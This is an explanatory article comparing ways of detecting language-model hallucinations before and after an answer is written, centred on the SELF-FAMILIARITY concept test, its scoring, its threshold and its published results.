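# Preventing hallucinations before a language model answers: withholding responses when the concepts in a prompt are unfamiliar

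## How does checking before an answer differ from checking it afterwards?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work by continuing text. They write essays, answer questions and summarise documents, but they also produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations.

*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2024) gives a typical example from 2023. A user told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that they were writing a paper about the drug Skytrofa, but didn't ask what it was for. The model replied that Skytrofa, also called molgradex, treats autoimmune pulmonary alveolar proteinosis, a rare disorder in which surfactant builds up in the air sacs of the lungs. Skytrofa is actually a growth-hormone drug for people who are short because their bodies secrete too little of the hormone. The lung disease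 exists, and the reply reads like an entry in a drug reference, so someone who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

A system could catch this error before or after the model answers. Post-generation detection judges the reply once the model has written it. A pre-generation check uses only the prompt to estimate whether the model would hallucinate. If that seems likely, the system withholds the answer and tells the user that it doesn't know the drug, which researchers call abstention. Luo and colleagues' pre-generation method, SELF-FAMILIARITY, tests how well the model knows each concept in the prompt (a drug, a person, a law) and lets it answer only if the resulting score clears a threshold. They call this prevention, a word that Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply instead to better data and better training. SELF-FAMILIARITY decides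 only whether the model's answer goes out and doesn't change its data or training.

### Why rare names invite invention

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A decoding rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values make the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,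 each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two half-sentences to explain how this leads to invented facts. After "Lionel Messi is a", the model has plenty of relevant training text to draw on, so it gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more probable than the others, but the decoding rule still has to pick a word. That word looks the same to the reader as one chosen with near certainty, and the rest of the answer builds on it. Something like this probably happened with Skytrofa, where a lung disease was the natural continuation once "molgradex" had appeared.

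A model could put a high probability on the words "I don't know", but often doesn't. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common explanation, that training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged abstention.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A model that has learned a popular misconception instead gives the same false answer every time. This distinction matters a great deal for any check that relies only on the model.

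### The zero-resource setting

In the zero-resource setting, the check may use the model itself but no search engine, database or other outside source of facts. It therefore cannot look up a correct definition of Skytrofa to compare with the model's. Luo and colleagues justify the restriction on practical grounds, citing tight budgets and places with no outside access.

Within this restriction, a check may ask the model any question, any number of times, and may read the model's internal numbers if the operator has access to them. It may also use small helper models. A common one is a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), which takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) defends using such a classifier on the ground that it can be far smaller than the language model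 and doesn't need the same knowledge. The classifier compares texts with each other, which doesn't require information about their subject, such as what Skytrofa is.

It is less clear whether some other checks count as "zero-resource". A second large model, asked directly whether a claim is true, draws on facts it learned in its own training. A check trained on examples of right and wrong answers may consult nothing when it is in use, but somebody has to mark those examples against known facts, so the term fits how the check is used better than how it is built.

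Manakul and colleagues score a passage's factuality by comparing it with other passages from the same model. When they compared it instead with the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article, the correlation between the scores from the method's best version and human ratings of factuality rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Outside facts therefore help when they are available, but the researchers doubt that anyone could keep a database for every possible use.

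### How post-generation detection works

A detector that checks an answer afterwards evaluates the prompt together with that particular answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under shared conditions, defines such a detector as a function G(Q, A) that should return 0 if answer A to prompt Q is truthful and 1 if it is a hallucination. In practice, detectors return a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off.

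The score that takes the least computation uses the token probabilities the model already computed while writing. If models tend to invent things when they spread probability over many tokens, an invented sentence should contain improbable tokens. The score can be the average negative log probability of the sentence's tokens, or the value for the least probable token alone. The average is more stable, but the least probable token is better for detecting one made-up name in an otherwise routine sentence.

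SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, needs only the model's text output. It has the model answer the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1, then checks whether these samples support each sentence of the original answer. In the most accurate version, a language model is given one sentence and one sample at a time and answers "yes" if the sample supports the sentence or "no" if it doesn't. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average over the samples is the sentence's hallucination score. The reasoning is that facts the model has learned will recur across the samples, while its inventions will vary.

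SelfCheckGPT scored 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3, in which human annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly false. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings of whole passages, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

Semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, also samples, but it measures the spread of meanings across the samples. The model answers a question ten times. An entailment test then puts two answers in one cluster if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same reply to a question about the capital of France. With P(c|x) for the probability that an answer to prompt x falls in cluster c, the score is

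SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x), summed over the clusters c.

In a simplified version that only counts answers, ten answers with one meaning score 0, an even split between two meanings scores about 0.69, and ten different meanings score about 2.3. The method can cluster answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

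Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets and reported an average AUC of 0.79. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy over exact wordings, without the clustering, had an AUC of 0.69.

Those results come from models of 2022 and 2023, and semantic entropy does worse on the later benchmark. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for semantic entropy, 0.74 for SelfCheckGPT with an NLI classifier, and 0.76 for perplexity, a token-probability score that needs no extra samples. With the newer Qwen3-14B, the figures were 0.59, 0.63 and 0.67. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues drew five samples per prompt where Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, and they included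 multiple-choice questions and questions with a source text attached. Still, these results make it hard to conclude that measuring agreement among samples is reliably worth the extra computation.

A second model can also judge the answer. It can check one text against another, as the yes-or-no step in SelfCheckGPT does, or use its own knowledge to judge whether the answer is true. Even checking one text against another takes a capable model, and Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a weaker version of GPT-3 couldn't do it effectively. The two stronger models they tried performed similarly. With four samples, the correlation with human ratings was 0.73 when GPT-3 checked its own passages and 0.76 when ChatGPT checked them.

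### Judging a prompt that has no answer yet

Lin and colleagues distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the prompt x and describes how much the possible answers vary. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on the prompt and a particular answer s. They found that confidence better predicts whether a given answer is correct, as one would expect, since it uses more information. Wang and Zhang's 2026 review of text-only methods, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction.

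A pre-generation check has no s. It has to judge the prompt, and for that it needs a target that covers every answer the model might give. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, define the target as the total probability of the wrong ones:

risk(x) = Σ P(a|x), summed over every incorrect answer a.

How likely a prompt is to produce a wrong answer depends on the decoding rule. Suppose a model has eleven possible single-token answers to a prompt. The right answer has probability 0.4, and each of the ten wrong answers has 0.06. Greedy decoding always picks the right answer because it is the most probable. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a wrong answer 60% of the time. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, which lowers the risk to about 18%.

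The designers of many earlier pre-generation checks ignored this. They had the model answer each training question once, greedily, and marked the question "safe" or "hallucination" based on that answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev point out that this label can be almost completely wrong about the risk, in either direction. A correct answer may be only slightly more probable than any other, while nearly all the remaining probability is on wrong answers. Or the most probable answer may be wrong, while the remaining probability is spread across many phrasings of the right one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sample ten answers per training question and use the fraction that are wrong. For the prompt above, that estimate would be right on average but typically off by about 0.15.

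In the same example, suppose the system samples an answer and SelfCheckGPT compares it with 20 further samples. If the answer is right, about eight samples agree with it and it scores 0.6. If it is wrong, about one agrees and it scores 0.94. A cut-off at 0.8 separates the two most of the time, so the user gets the right answer in roughly 40% of cases and hardly ever gets a false one. A check on the prompt has no answer to examine, so it has to treat all eleven possible answers alike. If it lets the model answer, 60% of the replies are false. If it withholds the response, that is a needless refusal whenever the model would have answered correctly, which is 40% of the time with sampling and every time with greedy decoding.

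If the answer with probability 0.4 is instead a popular misconception, and the truth is one of the ten answers with probability 0.06, SelfCheckGPT will pass the misconception and block the truth. The entropy of the distribution stays at about 2.05, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, but the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.94. Scatter can also mislead when more than one answer is defensible. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

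Nobody can calculate the risk of a live prompt from the model's probabilities alone. The risk is the total probability of the incorrect answers, and in the zero-resource setting nothing shows which answers are incorrect. Every pre-generation check therefore estimates the risk from something that tends to correlate with it. The definition also assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev concede that it doesn't apply to creative or open-ended tasks where correctness comes in degrees.

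Semantic entropy is computed from a batch of finished answers, so the literature usually classes it as a post-generation method. But its score is a U(x), which applies to the prompt rather than to any one answer, and it stays the same whichever answer the user sees. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method as detecting when a prompt is likely to produce a confabulation.

### Two senses of "before generation"

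Checking "before generation" can mean checking before the model writes any text, or only before it writes the answer. SELF-FAMILIARITY does the latter. It first has the model write quite a lot of test text, including an explanation of each concept in the prompt. The user never sees this text, but generating it still takes time and computing power.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev's checks don't generate any text. When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these hidden states, in this case the risk of a wrong answer. It estimates this risk before the model generates the first token of its answer.

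A probe needs training questions with known answers and access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell a model through a web interface generally don't provide. A written self-test needs no labeled examples, but it depends on the model's ability to carry out the test. Results for one kind of check are weak evidence about the other, even when both are called pre-generation detection.

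### Cost, length and style

A check made before the answer has less evidence than one made afterwards because it can use only the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev call this a structural limit of checking early, and in their tests the early probes came closest to matching the late ones when answers were short and tightly constrained. Some errors arise only as the model writes. For example, a model may have learned a lot about both people in a question but still make a mistake when connecting them.

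Checking before an answer takes less computation than checking it afterwards, though later checks add much computation only when they generate text repeatedly. A probe on the prompt uses numbers that the model has to compute anyway, and when it blocks an answer, the model doesn't have to write one. SelfCheckGPT requires far more computation because it compares each answer with extra samples. The biographies in its test averaged 185 tokens and eight sentences, so 20 extra samples came to about 3,700 tokens, and checking every sentence against every sample took about 160 further calls to a language model. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this much computation might be impractical, but they also found that four samples did nearly as well as 20. Token probabilities are already computed as the model writes the answer, so using them adds almost no computation. In Li and colleagues' benchmark,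 methods that generate repeatedly consistently required a lot of computation, but the extra evidence helped on only some tasks.

Luo and colleagues raise a different objection, that scores computed from a reply vary with its length and style. The question "Can sound travel in a vacuum?" and an instruction to judge the statement "Sound can travel in a vacuum" require the same knowledge but produce replies of different forms. A cut-off that suits one-word replies may not suit paragraphs. For example, if every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, although no token in the longer answer is less likely than those in the shorter one. Dividing the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens removes this effect. Farquhar and colleagues do this, but note that the correction has little theoretical justification.

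A check on the prompt avoids this problem because there is no reply to measure, but style can still affect it. One simple pre-generation check is to ask the model how confident it is. Wang and Zhang warn that confidence stated in words may reflect a learned manner of speaking, and that it changes with the wording of the request. Luo and colleagues claim that the style of the instruction doesn't affect their method, because it extracts the concepts and tests each one separately, though experiments would have to confirm this.

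Their broadest criticism of post-generation detection, that it cannot prevent hallucinations, holds only if the user sees the answer before the detector has finished. A system can instead hold the answer back, score it and discard it if the score is poor. Farquhar and colleagues propose using semantic entropy this way, refusing the questions that score highest, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends it as a safety check in medical work. Such a detector would have kept the Skytrofa reply from the user just as a check on the prompt would, provided that it recognised the reply as false.

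Checking an answer afterwards delays it, because a chatbot that normally shows its words as it produces them would have to hold back the whole answer until the check finished. It also wastes the computation spent on every discarded answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore present the early check as a complement to the late one. A check of the prompt that takes little computation can turn away the worst cases at the start, and a detector can then examine the answers the model writes.

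## How can a model test its own grasp of a concept?

In SELF-FAMILIARITY, the model writes a short explanation of each concept in the prompt. A program removes the concept's name from the explanation, and the same model then tries to identify the concept from the remaining text. Luo and colleagues treat success as evidence that the model knows the concept, without comparing the explanation with a correct one.

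### Finding the concepts

The program first lists the concepts in the prompt using a named-entity recogniser, a tool that picks out the names of particular things. The experiments used GPT-3.5 for this step, regardless of which model was being tested. GPT-3.5 is instructed to list all named entities in a stated domain, such as medicine or law, copying them exactly from the text and leaving out ordinary nouns. For the question "What is the usage of recently approved Beyfortus?", the list should contain only "Beyfortus", an antibody drug that protects infants against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

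The test is less self-contained than its name suggests because it relies on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 has to recognise that an odd string of letters is a name, though it supplies no facts about Beyfortus. The instruction also states the domain, which a real user's prompt may not make clear.

Recognisers often cut long names into pieces, so "2023 United States debt-ceiling crisis" may become "2023", "United States" and "debt-ceiling crisis". To restore the full name, the program sorts the pieces by their position in the prompt and joins two neighbours whenever the joined string also appears in the prompt. Without this step, the test could show that the model is familiar with "2023" and "United States" but fail to detect that it is unfamiliar with the crisis.

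The program then drops any concept covered by the 10,000 most frequent words in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. This saves time on words like "year" and "age", which models generally understand. It could also leave a new song or company untested if its name is an ordinary word.

Some prompts contain nothing to test. One of Luo and colleagues' examples, "Can sound travel in a vacuum?", contains only ordinary nouns. If the recogniser follows its instruction, it returns an empty list and the prompt gets no score, so the operator needs a default rule for such prompts.

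Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when extraction fails. On one set of general-knowledge questions where extraction was difficult, they skipped it. They had the model answer each question directly, then prompted it to identify the question from that answer. This version needs a finished answer to the user's question, so it is no longer a pre-generation check.

### Explaining, masking and guessing

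For each concept on the list, the program sends the model a fixed prompt:

Explain the "{concept}" within one short paragraph.

The model replies by greedy decoding, in at most 200 tokens. The program then replaces the concept's words in the explanation with "...", because the model could otherwise copy the name straight from the text. The masked explanation goes into a second prompt:

"{masked explanation}" is related to what?

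Luo and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, about Beyfortus. Without the test, the model answered that US regulators had approved the drug for type 2 diabetes. When the program asked it to explain the name alone, the model called Beyfortus a hypothetical term that combines "beyond" and "fortune". The two accounts were incompatible, and both were wrong. After masking, the model's reply to the second prompt began with the made-up word "beyondwealth". The familiarity score was 0.681, below the threshold.

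In another published case, the concept was ink wash painting, an East Asian style that uses black ink in different dilutions. The model explained it correctly and then named it from the masked text, adding that people also call it "sumi". The score was 0.960.

A program can't simply check whether the name appears in a free reply. The model might identify Pepsi as "Coca-Cola's biggest competitor", which is a correct guess in the wrong words. A check for the exact word would also give only a yes or a no. Luo and colleagues therefore look only at replies that contain the name, and take the score of the best one. For a concept c with masked explanation R*, the familiarity score is

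s(c) = the highest probability score of any reply to R* that contains c.

### Constrained beam search

Finding that best reply takes a special search. Greedy decoding follows a single path, so it can miss a more probable reply that begins with a slightly less probable word. Ordinary beam search follows several paths at once. With a beam size of three, it keeps the three most probable partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the three most probable results.

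Running this search and then discarding every reply that lacks the name doesn't work, as Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) explain in *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*. If only improbable texts contain the name, the beam would have to be impossibly large for any of them to survive to the end. Requiring the name at every step fails too, because a reply can't contain the name before the model has written it.

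Their solution keeps a separate beam for each stage of progress towards the requirement. Suppose that the required phrase is "ink wash painting" and that each word is one token. The program keeps four beams, which hold

- partial replies that haven't started the phrase,
- those that have just reached "ink",
- those that have just reached "ink wash", and
- those that contain the whole phrase.

At each step, the search extends every partial reply, puts each result in the beam for the amount of the phrase it has completed, and keeps the best few in each beam. It compares a reply that has just reached "ink" only with others at the same stage, so fluent replies that don't contain the phrase can't displace it. The search stops when a finished reply in the last beam is more probable than every unfinished one.

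Hugging Face's guide *Guiding Text Generation with Constrained Beam Search in Transformers* gives an example in which the program has to fit the phrase "is fast" into a sentence that starts with "The". Forcing the phrase in immediately gives "The is fast", which is nonsense. But the program also keeps "The dog is" and "The dog and" as candidates, and one step later it reaches "The dog is fast".

Luo and colleagues use a beam size of 30, limit replies to 15 tokens, and accept the name in lower case, in upper case or with an initial capital. The test requires direct control of the model's decoding, so they excluded models available only through a web interface, including GPT-3.5, which invented the Skytrofa reply.

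Anderson and colleagues originally used constrained search to make image captions mention objects that a separate image tagger had found. Their captioning model described one picture as a close-up of a cow, but the tagger had found a zebra, and the constrained search produced a caption about a zebra. In that setting, the tagger's output is good reason to include the required word. SELF-FAMILIARITY instead forces in a name that may be unfamiliar to the model and measures how improbable the reply becomes.

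The search is only approximate. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, study a popular variant that Hokamp and Liu (2017) introduced in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*. This variant groups partial texts by how many of the required tokens they contain, regardless of which ones. Texts that start with common required words therefore displace texts that start with rare ones, and the hardest word tends to come last. Papay and Klinger corrected this bias and found more probable texts, so the earlier search had missed some.

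The words in a single name have a fixed order, so this bias has little effect. But any beam search can drop a partial reply that would have become the best full reply. SELF-FAMILIARITY's score may therefore be lower than the true maximum, but it can't be higher.

### What does a score of 0.681 mean?

Luo and colleagues call s(c) a probability score but give no formula for it. It is unlikely to be the probability of the whole reply, judging by their case of the Nahel Merzouk protests, the unrest in France in June 2023 after a police officer killed a 17-year-old. The model placed the protests in Morocco in 2017 and linked them to the death of a fishmonger. The best reply containing the name was an ordinary sentence about demonstrations that broke off into "nahel merzouk protests", with no grammatical connection. That reply scored 0.6075, but a model is unlikely to write that exact string about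 60% of the time.

The scores make more sense as per-token averages, specifically geometric means, which correct for length. If so, for a 15-token reply, a score of 0.681 corresponds to a whole-reply probability of about 0.003, and 0.960 to about 0.54. The gap between Beyfortus and ink wash painting is then much wider in whole-reply probability than in the per-token scores.

Predictable words in the reply also raise this kind of average, even when the model is unsure of the name, which is the part that matters. Suppose the name takes up three tokens, each with probability 0.15, and the model is almost certain of the reply's twelve other tokens. The average is about 0.68, compared with 0.15 for the name alone. The best-scoring reply will often contain predictable filler, so even a name that the model can't guess may score 0.6 or more. If this reading is right, a familiarity score of 0.68 doesn't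 mean that the model is 68% likely to know the concept, and scores are informative only when compared with others from the same model.

### Why recovering the name might show knowledge

A model that has read a lot about ink wash painting has seen the name next to many descriptions of the style, so it can describe the style when given the name and recover the name from a description. It had little or no text about Beyfortus to learn from, so it made up an explanation from the sound of the word. Once the program has removed the name, that explanation could describe many other things. Luo and colleagues attribute the low score to this missing link between the name and the invented explanation.

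The Nahel Merzouk case fits the same account. The wrong explanation describes events resembling real protests in Morocco, which began in 2016 after a garbage truck crushed a fish seller. Nothing in it points to the name of a French teenager, so it got a low score even though it was detailed and fluent.

The score measures how strongly an explanation points to a name, so a false explanation can still score high. Suppose a model explains the Great Wall of China as the only human structure visible from the Moon. The claim is false, but many people repeat it, and the model would easily name the wall from it. Luo and colleagues designed the test for missing knowledge, and they say it can't deal with hallucinations that come from mistaken beliefs or faulty reasoning.

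Descriptive names cause a different problem because a model can explain them from their words alone. A model whose training data ended in 2021 has no information about the 2023 United States debt-ceiling crisis, but it could still explain the name as a dispute in Washington in 2023 over how much the government may borrow. That explanation is roughly right and makes the name easy to reconstruct, so the model could get a high score and still invent the dates, the negotiators and the outcome. "Beyfortus" reveals much less about its meaning, so the test should work better on brand names and surnames than on descriptive names.

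Masking is meant to limit this kind of guessing, but the published examples show that masked explanations can still contain parts of the answer. For ink wash painting, the program removed the full phrase at the start of the explanation but left "painting style" and "black ink" in place, so the model could still see two of the three words it had to guess. The model very probably does know the style, but some of its 0.960 score may come from copying. The Beyfortus explanation also named "beyond" and "fortune" as the parts of the word, although this didn't help the model much.

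The test can also fail a model that knows the concept. If the model explains an antibiotic as "a drug that treats bacterial infections", the explanation is true but fits hundreds of drugs, so the right name may get a low probability. The same can happen when a concept has several names. A model that is more likely to use "sumi" will give less probability to "ink wash painting", even though it knows what both refer to. Greedy decoding produces only one explanation, so if that one is vague, the test has no others to use.

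### Combining several concepts

A prompt may contain several concepts, and the gate needs one number. Luo and colleagues rank the concepts by how rare their words are and give the rarer ones more weight. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the positions of a concept's words in a frequency list, where the most common word has position 1, the frequency score of the concept is

f = exp(−p₁/H) × exp(−p₂/H) × … = exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + …)/H), with H = 100.

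A lower f means a rarer concept. The program sorts the concepts from rarest to most common and gives them the positions θ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The familiarity score of the whole prompt is then

s(prompt) = Σ 2^(−θ) s(c) / Σ 2^(−θ), summed over the concepts.

The rarest concept gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and dividing by the total makes the result an average.

Suppose that Beyfortus and ink wash painting both appeared in one prompt, with Beyfortus ranked as rarer. The combined score would be

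(1/2 × 0.681 + 1/4 × 0.960) / (1/2 + 1/4) ≈ 0.77.

The model's familiarity with Beyfortus hasn't changed, but the score has risen by 0.09 because the prompt also mentions a familiar concept. If the threshold were 0.75, the gate would withhold an answer about Beyfortus alone but allow one about Beyfortus and ink wash painting. A hallucination about one concept makes the answer false, however familiar the other is. Using the lowest concept score would avoid this problem, but it performed worse overall when Luo and colleagues tried it.

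The ranking is also flawed because it orders names mainly by how many capitalised words they have, and hardly at all by how often people write about them. The program gives every capitalised word, and every word missing from the frequency list, the last position on the list. If the list has 10,000 words, each such word multiplies f by exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A lower-case word in position 500 multiplies f by about 0.007, which reduces it far less.

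For example, in the question "Does Beyfortus prevent infection with Respiratory Syncytial Virus?", the formula treats the virus as rarer than the drug because its name has three capitalised words and the drug's has one. The virus gets a weight of 1/2 and the drug gets 1/4, even though doctors had written about the virus for decades before Beyfortus existed. If the virus scored 0.960, the combined score would be 0.87.

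Capital letters alone can change the result. "Ink Wash Painting", written as a title, would always rank as rarer than "Beyfortus", which would make the combined score in the earlier example 0.87 instead of 0.77. In lower case, the phrase ranks as more common only if the positions of its three words add up to less than the length of the list. The extraction step was meant to keep a prompt's style from affecting its score, but the ranking partly undoes this.

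The constant H does not affect the result, because it changes the size of every f but not their order, and the final formula uses only the order.

### Setting the threshold

The gate withholds the answer if the combined score is below a threshold h, and the program can identify the concept that the model doesn't seem to know. In the Beyfortus case, the test flagged the drug, and the program looked it up with a search engine and gave the result to the model, which then answered correctly. Using a search engine goes beyond the zero-resource setting.

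To set the threshold h, Luo and colleagues chose 192 concepts that they expected every model to know, drawing on Wikipedia's most popular pages and covering a range of fields. For each model, they ran the test on prompts about these concepts, estimated a 95% interval from the scores by bootstrapping, and set h to the midpoint of that interval. Bootstrapping means drawing many random samples from the existing scores, returning each score after drawing it, to see how much a result varies between samples.

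They don't say exactly what the interval describes. It could be the range that holds the middle 95% of the individual scores. If that range ran from 0.70 to 0.98, h would be 0.84. Or it could be a range for the average score, in which case h would be close to the average itself. Either way, h falls inside the range of scores that well-known concepts receive, so the gate will withhold answers about some things the model knows. About half of the well-known concepts would fail if the scores were spread evenly around their midpoint, but far fewer would if most scores were close to 1 and a few were much lower.

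The rule sets the threshold h without using unfamiliar concepts, so it gives the same value however they score. Suppose that value is 0.84 for some model. If unknown names usually score about 0.6 on that model, an operator could lower the threshold to 0.75, still catch most of them, and cause fewer needless refusals. If unknown names usually score about 0.9, perhaps because they are descriptive, a threshold of 0.84 lets most of them through.

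The rule is practical because a list of famous concepts is easy to compile and works for almost any model, whereas a list of unfamiliar ones would have to be different for each model, since each is trained on different texts. But an operator would normally want to weigh the harm of a false answer against that of a refusal, and the rule doesn't allow for this.

Each of the 192 prompts also concerns only one concept, but Luo and colleagues then apply the same threshold to averages over several concepts, where one low score has less effect. A prompt with an unknown name is therefore more likely to pass if it contains other names too.

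### CLUE, which scores concepts in the answers

In *CLUE*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) also break text into parts and score each one, but they score answers the model has already written. They object to giving a whole sentence one score because a single sentence can mix well-established facts with doubtful ones.

CLUE has the model answer the same prompt five times at temperature 1. A language model then lists the main ideas in each answer, and the program pools the lists and merges entries that mean nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues call these entries concepts, but many of them are short statements, such as "Apple's establishment in 1976", where a concept in SELF-FAMILIARITY is a named thing. An NLI classifier estimates the probability s(i, j) that answer i implies entry j. With N answers, the uncertainty of entry j is

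U(j) = −(1/N) Σ log s(i, j), summed over the answers i.

An entry that every answer clearly implies gets a value near 0, and the value rises as fewer answers support it.

In the example given for CLUE, the question is who founded Apple. The statement that Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne were the founders has an uncertainty of 0.004 because all the answers agree on it. The uncertainty is 0.175 for the founding year and 7.965 for Wayne's sale of his stake, because only one of the four answers shown mentions the sale. Wayne did sell his stake soon after the company began, but CLUE treats a fact that most answers omit much like one they contradict, so true but optional details can look like hallucinations.

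Wang and colleagues tested CLUE on GPT-3.5's answers to three sets of questions and report average AUCs of 0.87 to 0.88 for detecting hallucinated entries. These figures need some caution because an entry counted as hallucinated if the same NLI classifier found little support for it in a reference answer, so a true detail that the reference answer omitted could count as false. A separate study tested CLUE's scores against human judgments of relevance, though a relevant entry can still be false. People chose which of two entries was more relevant to a question, and CLUE's scores agreed with the majority in 91% of 100 cases. A version of SelfCheckGPT that scores whole sentences agreed with people's choices between sentences in 58% of cases.

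The two methods would catch different errors. Every model that Luo and colleagues tested was surely trained on text about Apple, so SELF-FAMILIARITY should let the question about its founders through, whatever details the model then adds about garages and share sales. CLUE can check those details one at a time, and it needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models that companies offer through a web interface. But it can run only after the model has written several full answers. And if all five answers said that Beyfortus treats diabetes, CLUE would give that claim a low uncertainty, while SELF-FAMILIARITY could still block the response because the name is unfamiliar.

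## How well did the concept test work?

Most hallucination datasets from 2023 and earlier consist of finished answers labeled as hallucinated or not, so they are of little use for testing a check that runs before the model answers. Luo and colleagues built their own dataset, Concept-7, which consists of prompts labeled according to how well a particular model knows the concept in each one.

### The Concept-7 dataset

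Concept-7 has 180 test concepts from seven fields: medicine, finance, music, art, law, physics and history. Of these, 106 are real. The researchers invented the other 74 by building on real names, so that no model could have learned about them. GPT-3.5 wrote two open-ended questions and one yes-or-no question about each concept. After the researchers discarded questions that didn't contain the concept's name, 515 prompts remained.

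To label the real concepts, the researchers had each model explain them. GPT-4 compared each explanation with a correct one and scored it from 1 to 9. Concepts that scored above 5 counted as familiar to that model and those below 5 as unfamiliar, and the researchers labeled those that scored exactly 5 by hand. All the invented concepts counted as unfamiliar. For Vicuna-13B, the researchers also paid three people per concept to give scores.

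In Concept-7, any prompt about an unfamiliar concept counts as one that would lead to a hallucination, so the AUC figures measure how well a method ranks prompts about familiar concepts above those about unfamiliar ones.

### Results on five models from 2023

The published tests cover five open chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Luo and colleagues compared SELF-FAMILIARITY with eight other methods, most of which they adapted from ways of detecting hallucinations after a model answers. Some methods have the model write one answer and use its token probabilities, and others have it write ten answers and measure how similar they are. The simplest method is to ask the model, "Are you familiar with all the {domain} concepts in '{instruction}'? Answer yes or no."

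| Model | AUC of SELF-FAMILIARITY | AUC of the best other method | AUC of the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.927 | 0.872 (similarity of ten answers) | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.909 | 0.885 (perplexity) | 0.322 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.926 | 0.697 (perplexity) | 0.511 |
| MPT-7B | 0.921 | 0.736 (similarity of ten answers) | 0.638 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.918 | 0.701 (perplexity) | 0.520 |

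SELF-FAMILIARITY did about equally well on all five models, while every other method did well on some and poorly on others. This consistency is the best evidence in its favour, because an operator can't easily tell in advance which of the simpler methods suits a new model. But its lead was large only on the three smaller models. On Llama-2 it beat perplexity, which takes far less computation, by 0.024.

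Some of the baseline figures also look odd. Perplexity is normally calculated from the average log probability of the answer's tokens and rises when that average falls, so the two scores should rank prompts in the same order and have the same AUC. But in the published results for Llama-2, perplexity has an AUC of 0.885 and average log probability has 0.720. At least one of the scores can't have been computed in the usual way from the same answers, which makes the size of SELF-FAMILIARITY's lead less certain.

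The direct question's AUC of 0.322 on Llama-2 is worse than guessing, so it tended to rank the prompts backwards. One possible cause is the scoring rule. If the reply contains "yes", the familiarity score is the reply's probability, and otherwise it is 1 minus that probability. This works for one-word replies but can reverse the scores of longer ones, because a reply's probability shrinks with each token. If a reply has 15 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole reply has probability 0.21, so a "yes" scores 0.21 and a "no" scores 0.79. Luo and colleagues don't publish the replies, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

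The direct question did much better when it named a single concept and its field instead of quoting the whole prompt. Its AUC was then 0.853 on Llama-2 and 0.902 on Vicuna, but only about 0.57 on Falcon and MPT. On Llama-2 its accuracy was 0.861, compared with 0.878 for SELF-FAMILIARITY. The direct question's weak results in the main test are therefore partly due to how the researchers asked it.

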